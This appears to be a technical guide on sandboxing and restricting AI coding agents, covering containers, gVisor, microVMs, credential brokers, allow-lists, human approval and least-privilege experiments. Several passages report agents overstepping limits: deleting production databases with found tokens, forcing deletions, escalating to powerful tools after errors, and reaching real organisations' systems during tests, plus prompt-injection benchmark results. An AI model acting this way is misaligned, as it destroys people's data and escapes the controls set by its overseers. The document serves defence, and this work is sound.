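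The Kore.ai figures on time are more useful for the formula, although they too are self-reported. Half the respondents take one to four hours to detect a malfunction, and a third take four to eight. To recover, 46% need one to four hours and 30% need longer. The booking company's one hour for detection therefore looks optimistic. Six hours each for detection and recovery would raise its improved figure from $24,900 to about $31,800.

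### Whether easy recovery invites wider access

Good backups might make operators careless. If engineers can restore a deleted table within two hours, they have less reason to deny an agent permission to delete tables, and more frequent errors could cancel out the savings from better recovery.

According to the formula, with p at 2% and five minutes of data loss, λ would have to rise from 0.5 to about 6.2 errors a year before E returned to $307,700. If wider access tripled the errors, E would be about $74,800, still less than a quarter of the starting figure. The company might reasonably accept that in exchange for an agent that gets more work done.

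But wider access can also change the damage an error does. Suppose the company also lets the agent export customer records, and R rises to an average of $200,000 per error. With three times as many errors, E is about $374,800, which is higher than before the company improved its backups. If the new permissions instead let one error in four destroy the backup, E is about $806,000 with three times as many errors. So the objection is right about access to backups and to data that could leak, but mostly wrong about access to data the company can restore.

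There is some evidence that wide access leads to more errors, but little evidence that good recovery leads companies to grant it. Enterprise Management Associates surveyed 202 technology and security leaders for the security vendor Cequence, and 65% said an agent had acted outside its intended scope. The resulting report, quoted in IT Brew's *Most organizations have agents acting outside of intended scope*, attributes this to the growing gap between what agents are allowed to do and what their tasks require. That is plausible, but proving it would require comparing companies that grant wide access with those that grant narrow access.

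The same survey is partial evidence against the objection. Only 32.7% of the organisations give agents the least access they need, and Infosecurity Magazine's *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope* adds that only 32.2% can detect and contain an out-of-scope action within minutes. Many companies evidently grant wide access without being able to stop an error quickly, so a sense of safety is unlikely to be their main reason, and convenience is a better explanation. An operator can guard against both motives by rerunning the formula before granting each new permission, with new values for p, L and R as well as λ.

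## Choosing the isolation boundary

An operator has to choose where an agent's commands run before deciding what the agent may do to other systems. At the booking company, the agent edits the website's code, installs packages and runs tests. Any of these commands could delete the wrong folder or read a password stored on the same machine, and a package from the internet might contain untrusted code. The isolation boundary stops these commands from affecting the rest of the machine.

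Programs use disks and networks by making system calls, which are requests to the kernel, the core of the operating system. For example, a test script that the agent runs would make a system call to open a file named `prices.csv`. The common isolation boundaries differ mainly in which kernel handles the call.

### An ordinary container

A container is a group of ordinary Linux processes with a restricted view of the machine. The group has its own file tree and process list, and limits on memory and processor time. When the script opens `prices.csv`, the call goes to the kernel of the host, the machine running the container. A filter checks whether the container may make this kind of call. If it may, the kernel finds the file in the container's tree and opens it.

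Every container on the host relies on the same kernel, so a bug in any permitted system call could give a program control of the host and everything on it. *Firecracker* (Agache, Brooker and colleagues, 2020), a paper from AWS, explains why tighter filters only partly help. A trivial Linux program needs 15 system calls, but a typical Ubuntu installation needs 224, so a strict filter breaks software and a loose one leaves most of the kernel exposed.

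Containers start quickly once their software is on the machine. *Nanvix* (2026), a paper on a competing kind of sandbox, measured 3.3 milliseconds for an ordinary process to start and answer its first request, and a container can't be much faster than that. Fetching the software takes far longer. In *Readie* (2026), Sivaraman, Li and colleagues timed a container whose image, the package of files it starts from, was not yet on the host. It took 17.4 seconds to become ready, including 15 seconds to download and unpack the layer that held three Python libraries.

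### A user-space kernel

gVisor, a sandbox from Google, places a second kernel between the container and the host. This kernel, the Sentry, imitates Linux but runs as an ordinary program without the host kernel's privileges, which is why engineers call it a user-space kernel.

The Sentry intercepts the script's call to open `prices.csv`, so the call never reaches the host kernel. If the file is on the host's disk, the Sentry can't open it directly. According to gVisor's overview, it has to send a request to a helper process called the Gofer, which controls access to the host's files. The Sentry handles many other calls alone. For instance, when a program requests its own process number, the Sentry looks it up in its own table.

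The Sentry still makes a small set of calls to the host kernel. To break out, an attacker would have to exploit the Sentry and the host kernel at once, and gVisor's security introduction says that the two share no code. It also says that gVisor does not protect against side-channel attacks, in which a program may be able to infer data from another sandbox on the same host through small timing differences in their shared processor. gVisor also does not stop a hijacked program from using any access that the operator gave its sandbox.

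In the *Nanvix* tests, a gVisor sandbox took a median of 161 milliseconds to start and answer a request, but one start in a hundred took about 1.2 seconds or longer. In *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)*, a post on gVisor's own blog, Perot and Chen (2026) claim that sandboxes start and stop "in milliseconds". The *Nanvix* figure includes setting up a network connection and a web server, which probably explains much of the difference.

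gVisor also slows some operations after start-up. *Caging the Agents* (2026), which describes a deployment in healthcare, estimates an extra 2 to 5 milliseconds for each new network connection and 20 to 40% for reading files in sequence. The paper considers this acceptable because each model query takes between half a second and three seconds. That is reasonable for an agent that mostly waits for the model, but less so for one that spends ten minutes compiling code between queries.

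gVisor does not implement every Linux system call, and *Sandlock* (2026) names build tools as a common source of trouble. Perot and Chen had to give a group of containers fixed network addresses because Docker's usual way of finding them by name did not work. But they also ran Chrome, PostgreSQL and Docker itself inside gVisor, so an operator should test the agent's actual tools before ruling it out.

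### A microVM

A virtual machine is a simulated computer with its own kernel, called the guest kernel. The program that runs it on the host is called a virtual machine monitor (VMM). A microVM leaves out most of the simulated hardware, such as USB and graphics, so it starts faster and uses less memory. AWS built Firecracker, a VMM that runs microVMs, and has used it in production since 2018.

The script's call now goes to the guest kernel, which finds `prices.csv` in its own file system. If the contents are not yet in memory, the guest kernel requests blocks by number from its virtual disk. Firecracker reads those blocks through the host kernel, but the script's call to open the file never reaches the host kernel. Agache and colleagues chose virtual disks over shared folders because file systems are large, complicated programs, and they wanted to keep untrusted code away from the host's file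 system.

If the script exploits a bug in the guest kernel, it controls only its own microVM. To escape, it must also exploit a flaw in Firecracker or in KVM, the part of Linux that supports virtual machines. Firecracker has about 50,000 lines of code, compared with over 1.4 million in QEMU, an older virtual machine monitor. A wrapper also restricts the Firecracker process to 24 system calls and 30 device-control commands. Neighbouring microVMs still share a processor, so AWS turns off some processor and memory features to make side-channel attacks harder.

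Published start-up times for Firecracker vary widely. Agache and colleagues at AWS reported in 2020 that it boots in under 125 milliseconds, while *Nanvix* measured 1,055 milliseconds in 2026. AWS used a stripped-down kernel with no network and timed the boot until the guest kernel launched its first process. *Nanvix* timed it until a web server inside the microVM answered a request. The choice of kernel alone can make nearly this much difference, since Ubuntu's default kernel added 900 milliseconds in AWS's tests. Starting from a snapshot cut the *Nanvix* figure to 69 milliseconds.

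In 2020, Firecracker used about 3 MB of memory per microVM, compared with 131 MB for QEMU, and the guest kernel needs additional memory. The microVM managed about 13,000 small disk reads a second on hardware capable of 340,000. Firecracker also did not force writes to the physical disk, so a crash could lose data that a program had treated as saved. AWS expected to fix both problems, but an operator who plans to keep a database inside a microVM should check the current version first.

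AWS found no Linux software that failed in Firecracker, apart from programs that need particular hardware. Compatibility varies more among tools built on other microVMs. *SideKernel* (2026) ran 23 capability tests on five macOS sandboxes for coding agents. Docker Sandboxes and SideKernel, the paper's own tool, passed 19, while the other three passed 12. The paper cautions against generalising from this result because the tools have different purposes.

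Docker Sandboxes gives each agent session its own microVM with a private copy of Docker's background service. Docker's *Why MicroVMs* (2026) explains that coding agents often need to build and run containers, and that doing so from inside a container usually requires privileges that weaken the isolation. Docker wrote a new virtual machine monitor because Firecracker does not run on macOS or Windows, so it warns readers not to assume that Firecracker's boot time and memory use apply to Docker Sandboxes. Docker promises isolation with "no tradeoff", but the four failed tests suggest some loss of compatibility.

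### A separate machine or account

On a separate physical machine, the script's call goes to that machine's own kernel. If the agent exploits a bug in that kernel, it can take over the whole machine, but production runs on a different kernel. A rented cloud server is usually a virtual machine, so it shares hardware and the provider's virtualisation software with other customers.

A separate cloud account limits which resources an agent's administrative commands can affect, though it doesn't change how the kernel handles system calls. An agent with full rights over one account can delete everything in it, but can't delete anything in another account unless someone has linked the two. If Alexey Grigorev had moved his new website to a separate account and given the agent credentials only for that account, `terraform destroy` could not have deleted the DataTalks.Club course platform.

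Separate machines run almost any software, but they are slow to start and the operator pays for idle capacity. Agache and colleagues put typical virtual machine start-up at several seconds, and InfoQ's *AWS Launches Lambda MicroVMs for Isolated Agent and User Code Execution* mentions start-up times of minutes. AWS once ran Lambda this way, giving each customer separate virtual machines with containers inside them. It switched to Firecracker partly because small jobs were hard to pack efficiently onto fixed-size machines.

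The start-up times in the table are the *Nanvix* medians unless stated otherwise.

| Boundary | Shared with the host | What a fault can reach | Start-up | Memory | Compatibility |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Container | The whole kernel | The host and its other containers, through one kernel bug | Near 3.3 ms for a bare process; 17.4 s if the image must be downloaded (Sivaraman and colleagues) | Little extra | Nearly all Linux software, less with strict filters |
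| gVisor | A few kernel calls; the processor | Its own sandbox; the host only through flaws in both kernels | 161 ms | Grows and shrinks with use | Most Linux software; some build tools fail |
| Firecracker | KVM, disk and network services, the processor | Its own microVM; the host through a flaw in Firecracker or KVM | 1,055 ms, or 69 ms from a snapshot | About 3 MB plus the guest kernel | Linux software without special hardware needs |
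| Separate machine or account | Nothing if physical; the provider's virtualisation in the cloud | That machine or account | Seconds to minutes | A whole machine | Almost everything |

### How much start-up time matters

Suppose one of the booking company's runs makes 200 tool calls. If the whole run uses one sandbox, choosing Firecracker over gVisor adds about 0.9 seconds. If every call gets a fresh sandbox, start-up takes 211 seconds in total with Firecracker, 32 with gVisor and 14 with Firecracker snapshots. An agent usually needs the files from its previous step, so one sandbox per run is the natural choice, and the 0.9-second difference hardly matters.

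The figures matter more to a service that runs many tiny programs. *Sandlock* argues that containers and microVMs are excessive for a Python program that runs for 50 milliseconds. It restricts an ordinary process with Linux's own controls and aims to start in under 10 milliseconds. That may suit a calculation on harmless data, but the program still calls the host kernel.

Loading software often takes longer than creating the isolation boundary. Sivaraman and colleagues found that in 30.8% of 6,833 agent sessions, the agent needed new packages after its first step, so an operator can't always prepare the right image in advance. Importing a large Python library from disk took one to seven seconds, depending on the library and whether its code was already compiled. Restoring a snapshot with the library already in memory took 0.29 to 0.42 seconds. An operator with slow sandboxes should therefore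 check the image before weakening the isolation.

### What "dedicated" adds

All of these boundaries can fail, so it matters what an agent can reach if it escapes. A dedicated machine is used only for the agent, so an agent that breaks out of its container there finds no customer database, saved developer passwords or work from other teams. Microsoft's advice to run OpenClaw on a dedicated machine relies on this separation, which helps even when the container is an ordinary one.

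When cloud providers call a microVM "dedicated", they mean that it has its own kernel, memory and files. It may still share a physical server with thousands of others. An operator worried about side-channel attacks from other customers would need a physical server to itself, which few small companies can justify.

Lambda reserves each microVM for one customer's function but reuses it for successive requests for up to 12 hours, so a request may read a bad file left by an earlier one. Creating a new sandbox for each run prevents this.

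### The life of an AgentCore session

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, AWS's hosting service for agents, gives each session its own microVM and a time limit. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* describes how a session works.

1. The customer's application sends a first request with a session ID. AgentCore starts a microVM for that ID. According to AWS's *microVMs*, the newer of its two platform versions restores a prepared snapshot at this point instead of setting up the agent from scratch.
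2. While the agent works, the session is active. Further requests with the same ID go to the same microVM, where the agent finds its earlier files.
3. When the agent has no request to process, the session becomes idle. An agent that is still working in the background has to report that it is busy, or AgentCore treats it as idle too.
4. AgentCore destroys the microVM after 15 idle minutes or eight hours in total, unless the customer has changed these limits. It also does so if the customer stops the session or a health check fails. It clears the memory, and the files disappear unless the customer has set up separate storage for them.
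5. If another request arrives with the same ID, AgentCore creates a new microVM, which can run for up to eight more hours.

The eight-hour limit therefore applies to one environment, not to the whole task. Suppose the booking company's agent finishes a bug fix at 09:40 but does not upload it to the code repository. When the engineer returns at 10:30, the fix is gone. The company should have the agent upload finished work as it goes, or set up the separate storage.

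Destroying the microVM also removes some harmful leftovers. If the agent had saved its mistaken delete as a nightly job inside the microVM, that job would be gone, but a job saved in PostgreSQL's own scheduler would still run the following night.

### What AWS leaves to the customer

AWS does not check that a session ID belongs to the person using it. Suppose the booking company launches an assistant for cottage owners, and a bug in its website sends one owner's request with another owner's ID. AgentCore would route the request to the other owner's microVM, and the assistant could reveal that person's income even though the microVMs were still isolated from each other. To prevent this, the company has to link each ID to a logged-in user on its own servers.

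According to AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime*, AWS secures the microVM boundary and the network infrastructure and patches the operating system's kernel. The customer is responsible for the agent's code, container image and network rules, the commands that run in the session, and protection against prompt injection.

The customer also sets the permissions of the role the agent runs under, and any code in the microVM can obtain that role's credentials. AWS warns that the permissions its command-line tool generates are too broad for production. If the customer keeps them, code in the microVM may be able to change much of the account despite the strong isolation.

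Ordinary file permissions don't restrict the agent inside the microVM. If the customer attaches persistent storage, AgentCore records a file's permissions but doesn't enforce them, because the agent is the only user. Marking a configuration file read-only would not stop the agent from overwriting it.

### Why the harness, sandbox and log are separate

On AgentCore, the customer's agent program and the shell commands share one microVM. Anthropic's hosted service, Managed Agents, similarly began with the harness, the sandbox and the session log in one container, but Anthropic then separated them.

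If the shared container crashed, the session was lost, including the log that could have shown what happened. If it stopped responding, Anthropic's engineers could not tell whether the cause was a bug in the harness, a lost network packet or a dead container, because all three looked the same from outside. To find out, an engineer had to open a shell in the container, but the container often held a user's data, so in practice engineers could not debug it.

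The arrangement was also awkward for customers, because the harness was designed to have everything the agent worked on in the same container. A customer who wanted the agent to work inside a private network had to connect that network to Anthropic's or run the harness itself.

In the new design, the harness runs outside the container and calls the sandbox like any other tool, sending a command and receiving text. If the sandbox fails, the harness reports a failed tool call to the model, which can request a new sandbox. If the harness fails, a new one reads the separately stored log and continues from the last recorded event. Wu and colleagues found in tests of interrupted workflows that resuming this way can still repeat or skip a payment.

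Anthropic reports that preparing a container only when the agent needs one cut the median wait for a response's first token by about 60% and the 95th-percentile wait by over 90%. Previously, even a session that never ran a command had to wait for a container to start and copy the code repository. Anthropic gives no times in seconds and does not claim that commands run faster. File edits may be slightly slower, because they used to be direct system calls and now cross a service boundary.

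For the booking company, the separate log is the most useful part of this design. If the agent wipes its sandbox, or the company destroys the sandbox after a run, an engineer can still see which statement deleted the bookings. The sandbox must have no permission to change the log, or the agent could damage the log too.

For agents such as OpenClaw, which can repair and change their own harness, Perot and Chen instead recommend putting the harness in a sandbox as well, so the operator can reverse a harmful change. But they agree with Anthropic that credentials belong outside the sandbox, and they also keep the policy engine, which decides what the agent may do, out of the agent's reach.

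### Containers or microVMs

The best argument for containers is that most companies already know how to run them. They also work on almost any rented server, whereas Firecracker needs hardware virtualisation, which not every cloud server offers. On a dedicated machine, an agent that escapes its container can do little damage. AWS abandoned its combination of containers and virtual machines partly because it was hard to pack many customers' jobs together, and a company with one agent doesn't have that problem.

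None of the agents in the three publicised deletions needed to break out of a sandbox, so the booking company would gain more from fixing its permissions than from replacing containers with microVMs.

MicroVMs are most justified when several customers share a machine, because a single kernel bug could then expose all of them. They also suit agents that build and run containers, and agents that install unfamiliar packages on a machine with something worth protecting.

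Cost is a weaker objection to microVMs than it seems. InfoQ quotes a Reddit user who calculated that the smallest practical setup on Lambda MicroVMs, a service AWS launched in June 2026, costs $3.03 a day. At that price, the booking company would pay about $1,100 a year to run one constantly, or $92 a year to run it two hours a day and shut it down in between. Both are small compared with the $20,000-plus it expects to lose each year to agent errors. The user also put the price at more than nine times the spot price of Fargate, AWS's container service. But spot prices are discounts for capacity that AWS can take back at short notice, and Agache and colleagues report that Fargate itself runs on Firecracker microVMs, so the comparison doesn't show how much more a microVM costs than a container.

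The following table suggests a starting point. A tenant is a customer or team whose data others must not see.

| Trust in the code | Tenants | Length of run | Suggested boundary |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Staff wrote or reviewed it | One | Any | Ordinary container |
| The agent writes it, with approved packages | One | Minutes to hours | Container on a dedicated machine, or a microVM if the agent builds containers |
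| The agent writes it and installs packages freely | One | Seconds | gVisor if the tools work in it, otherwise a microVM started from a snapshot |
| The agent writes it and installs packages freely | One | Minutes to hours | MicroVM on a dedicated machine, destroyed after the run |
| The agent or a customer writes it | Several | Seconds | New microVM for each customer's job, started from a snapshot |
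| The agent or a customer writes it | Several | Minutes to hours | MicroVM for each session, with a time limit and finished work saved elsewhere |
| Probably hostile | Any | Any | MicroVM on a separate machine in its own cloud account |

The booking company's agent installs packages, has one tenant and usually runs for less than an hour. The company therefore chooses a new microVM for each run, on a dedicated machine. It puts that machine in a separate cloud account, which costs almost nothing and keeps administrative mistakes from affecting production. The harness runs on another small server, which also stores the log.

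### When the boundary has a gap

A strong boundary is little use if its settings leave a way around it. gVisor's `runsc do` command, meant for quick trials, lets the sandbox read every file on the host by default. An operator who used it for real work would expose every readable password file on the machine. Sharing a whole home folder with a microVM similarly exposes the files in that folder.

Leading laboratories have had such failures too. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that misconfigured evaluations had let models under test reach the systems of real organisations. In August OpenAI published a technical report on agents that had reached an outside company's systems during a security test. gVisor's *Security Model* warns that a sandbox can't replace a secure architecture, because an attacker who can reach a vulnerable service over the network may not need to break out of the sandbox.

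The booking company should therefore test the boundary from inside before the agent's first run. An engineer can open a shell in the sandbox and try to read a dummy password file on the host, connect directly to the production database and alter the log. All three attempts should fail. The engineer should also confirm that the intended sandbox is running, since a wrong setting can start an ordinary container instead. An easy way to check for gVisor is to run `dmesg`, which prints the kernel's messages, because the Sentry returns joke entries such as "Committing treasure map to memory".

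## Limiting which services, credentials and data the agent can reach

A sandbox limits what an agent's commands can do to the machine they run on, but a credential works over the network from any machine. If the booking company leaves a token with full rights over its production cloud account in the agent's microVM, one web request from inside can delete the production database, even though the microVM is working as designed.

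PocketOS's AI agent deleted the company's database using a token it found in an unrelated file. Darren Guccione, whose company sells identity software, argues that an agent that can find a token and call a delete function has privileged access, regardless of its instructions (quoted in Alger, 2026, *Company Database Deleted by AI Agent*).

### From a task to a list of permissions

An operator can work out an agent's permissions in four steps.

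1. **List the services the task needs.** The booking company's agent needs the code repository, the software packages, the database and the staging servers. It doesn't need the payment provider, so it gets no access to it.
2. **Write down the allowed operations on each service, and whose data they may affect.** In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a national cyber agency, drew attention to an assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. It had also removed another customer from a waiting list, which it could not reverse. "May change bookings" was too broad a permission for that task.
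3. **Create a separate identity for each agent in each environment.** The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), written with five agencies from the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends giving each agent its own cryptographic keys. The operator can then revoke one agent's access without stopping the others, and can tell from the logs which agent acted.
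4. **Refuse everything else.** The rules list what the agent may do, and any request that matches no rule fails.

Most agents have much broader access than their tasks need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) describes a coding assistant connected to GitHub with an older type of access token. The token gives the assistant about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs only two read-only tools.

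*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends restricting more than which tools an agent can use. An operator can also limit a tool's arguments, the amount of data it returns, and the rights an agent passes to any sub-agents it starts. At the booking company, a limit on arguments could let the agent restart `staging-web` but no other server.

Separate identities only help if the agents can't read each other's credentials. AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances* warns that when several agents share one of these rented servers, any code on it can read all their credentials. Agents with different permissions therefore need different sessions.

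### A brokered request, step by step

A broker, such as the company's database proxy, is a program outside the sandbox that holds the credentials and adds them to the agent's requests. The agent also sends web requests from its shell, for instance to restart a staging server after a fix, and these go through a web proxy.

1. The agent runs a command that asks the cloud provider to restart `staging-web`. The request contains a placeholder instead of a credential. The sandbox's network rules allow connections only to the proxy, so the request goes there.
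2. The proxy identifies the session that sent the request. In *Aegis OS* (2026), a runtime for coding agents, each Linux sandbox has its own random token for this purpose, so one agent can't borrow another's identity.
3. The proxy checks the destination, the operation and the server's name against the rules for the agent's staging identity. It also removes any credential that the agent has added. If no rule matches, the proxy returns an error and sends nothing to the provider.
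4. The proxy obtains a credential that works for 15 minutes and only in the staging account, and puts it where the placeholder was.
5. The provider checks the credential against its own permissions and restarts the server.
6. The proxy removes any secrets from the reply and returns it to the sandbox. It logs the time, session, identity, operation and result, but not the credential.

Web traffic is normally encrypted, so the proxy has to decrypt the request in step 3. If it only forwards the encrypted connection, it can detect the provider's hostname but not whether the request restarts a server or deletes a volume.

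A token's short lifetime mainly protects against theft. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) adds protection by binding each token to one agent's identity, so a stolen copy is useless elsewhere. Neither measure prevents the agent's own mistakes. The PocketOS deletion took nine seconds, so a 15-minute token would have lasted long enough to allow it.

### Brokered credentials and secrets in the sandbox

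The simpler arrangement is to store the token in the sandbox, usually in a file or an environment variable. *Caging the Agents* reports an internal audit of agents that found secrets in shell start-up files, configuration files that any user could read, and project folders.

| Event | Secret in the sandbox | Brokered credential |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The agent prints its settings into a log | The secret leaks | There is no secret to leak |
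| An attacker takes control of the agent | They can copy the token and use it until it expires or someone revokes it | They can send permitted requests while the session lasts |
| The agent tries an operation outside its task | It succeeds if the token allows it | The proxy can refuse it |
| The agent makes a mistake within its permissions | It succeeds | It succeeds |
| The proxy fails | No effect | All brokered requests fail |

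Anthropic moved its credentials out of the sandbox partly because giving the agent a token with limited permissions means guessing what a model can't do with it, and models keep getting more capable.

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested a broker made by their own company. Code in the sandbox searched its environment variables and 12 common file locations for secrets. It also sent requests to three websites that return whatever they receive, to see whether the broker would attach a credential for the wrong destination. The code found no secret, and a request to GitHub worked without one. All 16 checks passed, but they did not cover redirects, which can send a request on to a different site.

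The broker reduced the risk from excessive permissions much less than the risk from exposed keys. Kenney and colleagues scored each risk out of 25 before and after adding the broker. The score for a key pasted into a prompt fell from 25 to 4, but the score for a connection with too many rights fell only from 20 to 15. These scores are the researchers' own judgements, but the reasoning is sound, since a token that can delete volumes can still do so when a proxy holds it.

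A broker also fails if the agent can go around it. AWS warns that its own gateway's controls apply only to traffic that passes through it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) lists three remedies, from weakest to strongest, and the booking company uses all of them. The operator can check the configuration for built-in shell or web tools that duplicate the brokered ones, put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway, or keep every secret on the gateway.

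### Network allow-lists

An allow-list names the destinations that the sandbox may contact. It can stop an agent from connecting directly to the production database, or from downloading a program from an unknown site or sending customer data there.

Operators often make allowlist entries too broad. If an entry covers all of Amazon's S3 storage service, a hijacked agent can upload data to an attacker's storage bucket. For agents that use S3 only to download their container images, AWS advises limiting access to the bucket that holds those images.

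A list of hostnames also can't allow a harmless operation while blocking a destructive one at the same address. Railway's API uses GraphQL, a query language in which all operations normally go to one web address, with the operation named in the request's body. A proxy would have to read that body to allow a domain change but refuse `volumeDelete`.

### Read-only replicas and separate accounts

An agent that investigates a problem or writes a report can usually work on a replica. A PostgreSQL replica in read-only mode rejects every write, even from an administrator. But it has the same user accounts and passwords as the main database, so an agent configured with the wrong server address may log in to the main database with the same password. The company therefore creates `agent_read`, an account that can only read on either server. Read-only access doesn't keep data confidential, so the company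 has to withhold guests' contact details separately.

Separate cloud accounts for production and staging make a staging credential useless in production. When staff break this separation, they usually do it for convenience. They may give a staging identity permission to deploy to production, or copy the production database into staging along with the API keys in its settings table. Either mistake gives an agent on a staging task a route to live systems.

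### Deletion protection and delayed deletion

Many cloud databases have a deletion-protection setting. While it is on, the provider refuses to delete the database. This stops a stray delete request, but an agent that can also change settings can switch the protection off first, which may take a one-line edit in Terraform. The setting also protects only the database server as a whole. `DELETE` and `DROP TABLE` still work inside it because the provider doesn't inspect SQL.

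With delayed deletion, the provider or application hides the data at once but erases it days later. The delay is worth having because even an agent with a well-chosen identity can delete the wrong volume, as can an engineer. Guccione, however, regards the delay Railway added as a late fix for a problem of identity and access.

A delay before permanent deletion fails if the agent can skip it. Some services offer an option to erase immediately, and an agent may try it after a normal deletion fails, much as the agent in Mergify's account used `--force` on every folder. The delay must also be long enough for someone to notice the deletion, so seven days is too short for a table that staff use once a month.

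### Human approval

For a destructive request, the broker can wait for a person's approval before obtaining a credential that is valid only for that operation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend human approval for actions such as deleting critical records. They say designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They also advise holding any request to delete logs until a person has reviewed it.

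Parkinson and colleagues cite a vendor's report that users of its coding agent accepted 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests may have been harmless, but someone who has clicked "yes" 40 times is unlikely to study the next prompt. The company should therefore ask for approval rarely, and each prompt should include facts that the broker has looked up itself. For example, if the agent asks to delete what it believes is a broken staging volume, the prompt should show that volume 0482 is in the production account and attached to a running database, so that the engineer can see the mistake.

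Operators can also defeat approval with an "always allow" button, or by letting the agent use an account that can approve its own requests.

### The booking company's permission table

| Service | Identity | Allowed | Only with approval | Refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Code repository | `agent-code` | Read the website's code; push to new branches | Merge into the main branch | Other repositories; settings |
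| Software packages | None | Download from the company's mirror | Nothing | Publish packages |
| Staging database | `agent_staging` | Change any data or table | Nothing | Change user accounts |
| Production replica | `agent_read` | Read bookings without contact details | Nothing | Write anything |
| Production database | `agent_maint` | Change or remove up to 50 bookings a day | Larger changes; changes to a table's structure | Delete tables; change user accounts |
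| Staging cloud account | `agent-stage-ops` | Restart servers; create volumes | Delete a staging volume | Change permissions or deletion protection |
| Production cloud account | None | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |
| Payments, email and backups | None | Nothing | Nothing | Everything |

An engineer has to read the agent's code before approving a merge into the main branch, because code there runs on the production servers with the website's own credentials. Without this review, a faulty clean-up script written by the agent could delete data that the agent itself has no permission to access.

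PostgreSQL has no built-in way to enforce a limit of 50 rows a day, so the company removes `agent_maint`'s direct right to update or delete bookings and lets it run two database functions that make these changes and keep count. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) proposes the same principle for secrets, giving the agent a narrow action instead of a key. The limit has to cover updates as well as deletions, because one `UPDATE` could mark all 240,000 bookings as cancelled. `agent_maint` also must not own the bookings table, because the owner of a PostgreSQL table can always delete it.

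With these limits, the agent's attempt to remove 200 test bookings would have needed approval. The engineer would have seen that the request covered 60,200 rows and refused it, but approving it without reading the number would still have deleted the 60,000 real bookings.

### Testing the table against a mistaken volume deletion

Suppose the agent can't log in to the staging database and decides to delete the database's storage volume and start again. It takes the volume number, 0482, from an old configuration file, but volume 0482 holds the production database. In each step below, we assume that the previous protection has failed.

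1. The proxy looks up volume 0482, finds that it isn't in the staging account and refuses the request.
2. If the rule covers any volume, the proxy asks an engineer for approval. The engineer sees the words "production account" and refuses.
3. If the engineer approves without reading, the proxy adds a staging credential. The provider refuses it because the volume belongs to another account.
4. If staging and production share an account, the credential is valid, but deletion protection blocks the request.
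5. If the protection is off, the provider hides the volume and erases it after seven days. The site goes down, but an engineer can bring the volume back.
6. If the provider erases volumes immediately, the company needs a backup.

The result changes if the agent finds an engineer's production token in an old script, as the PocketOS agent did with its token. A proxy that decrypts requests removes the token, so the deletion fails. But if the proxy only forwards encrypted traffic, the token gets through and the provider accepts the request as the engineer's. That one proxy setting would defeat the first three protections, and the fourth would hold only if the engineer's token can't turn off deletion protection. The company should therefore scan its repository for secrets before the agent's first run. It should also send a delete request for a worthless test volume in the production account, using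 a real token, and confirm that the proxy blocks it.

### What experiments have measured

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) tested rules that limit which tools an agent can call and with what arguments. A language model writes the rules from the user's request, and they might, for example, allow Slack messages only to a user called `alice`. An ordinary program then checks every tool call and blocks any that the rules don't allow. The language model can propose new rules as the agent learns more, and a logic solver compares them with the old ones. Progent applies a change automatically if it only narrows the agent's permissions, and asks for approval if it widens them.

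The tests used two prompt-injection benchmarks. On AgentDojo, 39.9% of attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, the success rate was 70.3% without Progent and 3.9% with it. These results assume a careless user who approves every wider permission. When a person reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded. Only 6% of rule changes on that benchmark needed approval.

Shi and colleagues report that agents completed normal tasks at most marginally less often with Progent. A cruder defence, which removed whole tools before the task began, caused more tasks to fail and stopped fewer attacks. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent doesn't address harmful text in an agent's answers, and that people make errors when they write rules by hand.

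For the booking company, the larger gap is that both benchmarks measure attacks and not the agent's own mistakes. An attacker usually needs a tool call unrelated to the user's task, which is easy to block, but an agent that makes an honest mistake often uses the right tool on the wrong data. Rules written for "remove the test bookings" would have to allow deletion, and they might well have allowed the agent's faulty statement.

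Narrower permissions can also stop legitimate work. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, used tasks from an invented company and weighted each permission by its risk. Limiting agents to their department's permissions removed 27.9% of the weighted total. Adding a classifier, a small model that predicts which permissions each task needs, raised this to 84.4%. But the classifier withheld at least one necessary permission in 21% of the 100 test tasks. Claude Haiku 4.5 withheld a necessary permission in only 11% of tasks, but it granted an unnecessary one in 42%, compared with the classifier's 23%.

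Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system must withhold necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and be right about at least 90% of the permissions it grants. Neither model met both conditions at any setting. The 84.4% also looks better than it should, because it counts permissions that the classifier wrongly removed. At ten tasks a day, the booking company could expect about two interruptions. A fixed table reviewed by staff is the better choice for a company with one agent and a few kinds of task.

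Operators can't rely on an agent to choose a less powerful tool when it would be enough for the job. In *When Lower Privileges Suffice*, Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) ran 11 models through 544 simulated scenarios. In each one, three limited tools and three more powerful ones could all do the job. Six of the models used a powerful tool unnecessarily in more than 30% of cases. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 did so in under 10%.

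Agents chose powerful tools more often after temporary errors. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 cases, after trying one limited tool in 13, and after trying two in 35. The PocketOS agent also switched to a more powerful token after a credential failed. Newer models may behave better, but an operator who removes the powerful tool doesn't have to rely on that.

Labeling tools by privilege level helps somewhat when an agent needs both limited and powerful tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) tested eight models on the same scenarios and added each tool's privilege level to its description. Unnecessary use of powerful tools fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, but most models only delayed using them until the limited tools had failed. Adding an instruction to use the least privilege worked better. In the best configuration,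 the share of scenarios completed without a powerful tool rose from 18.8% to only 51.1%.

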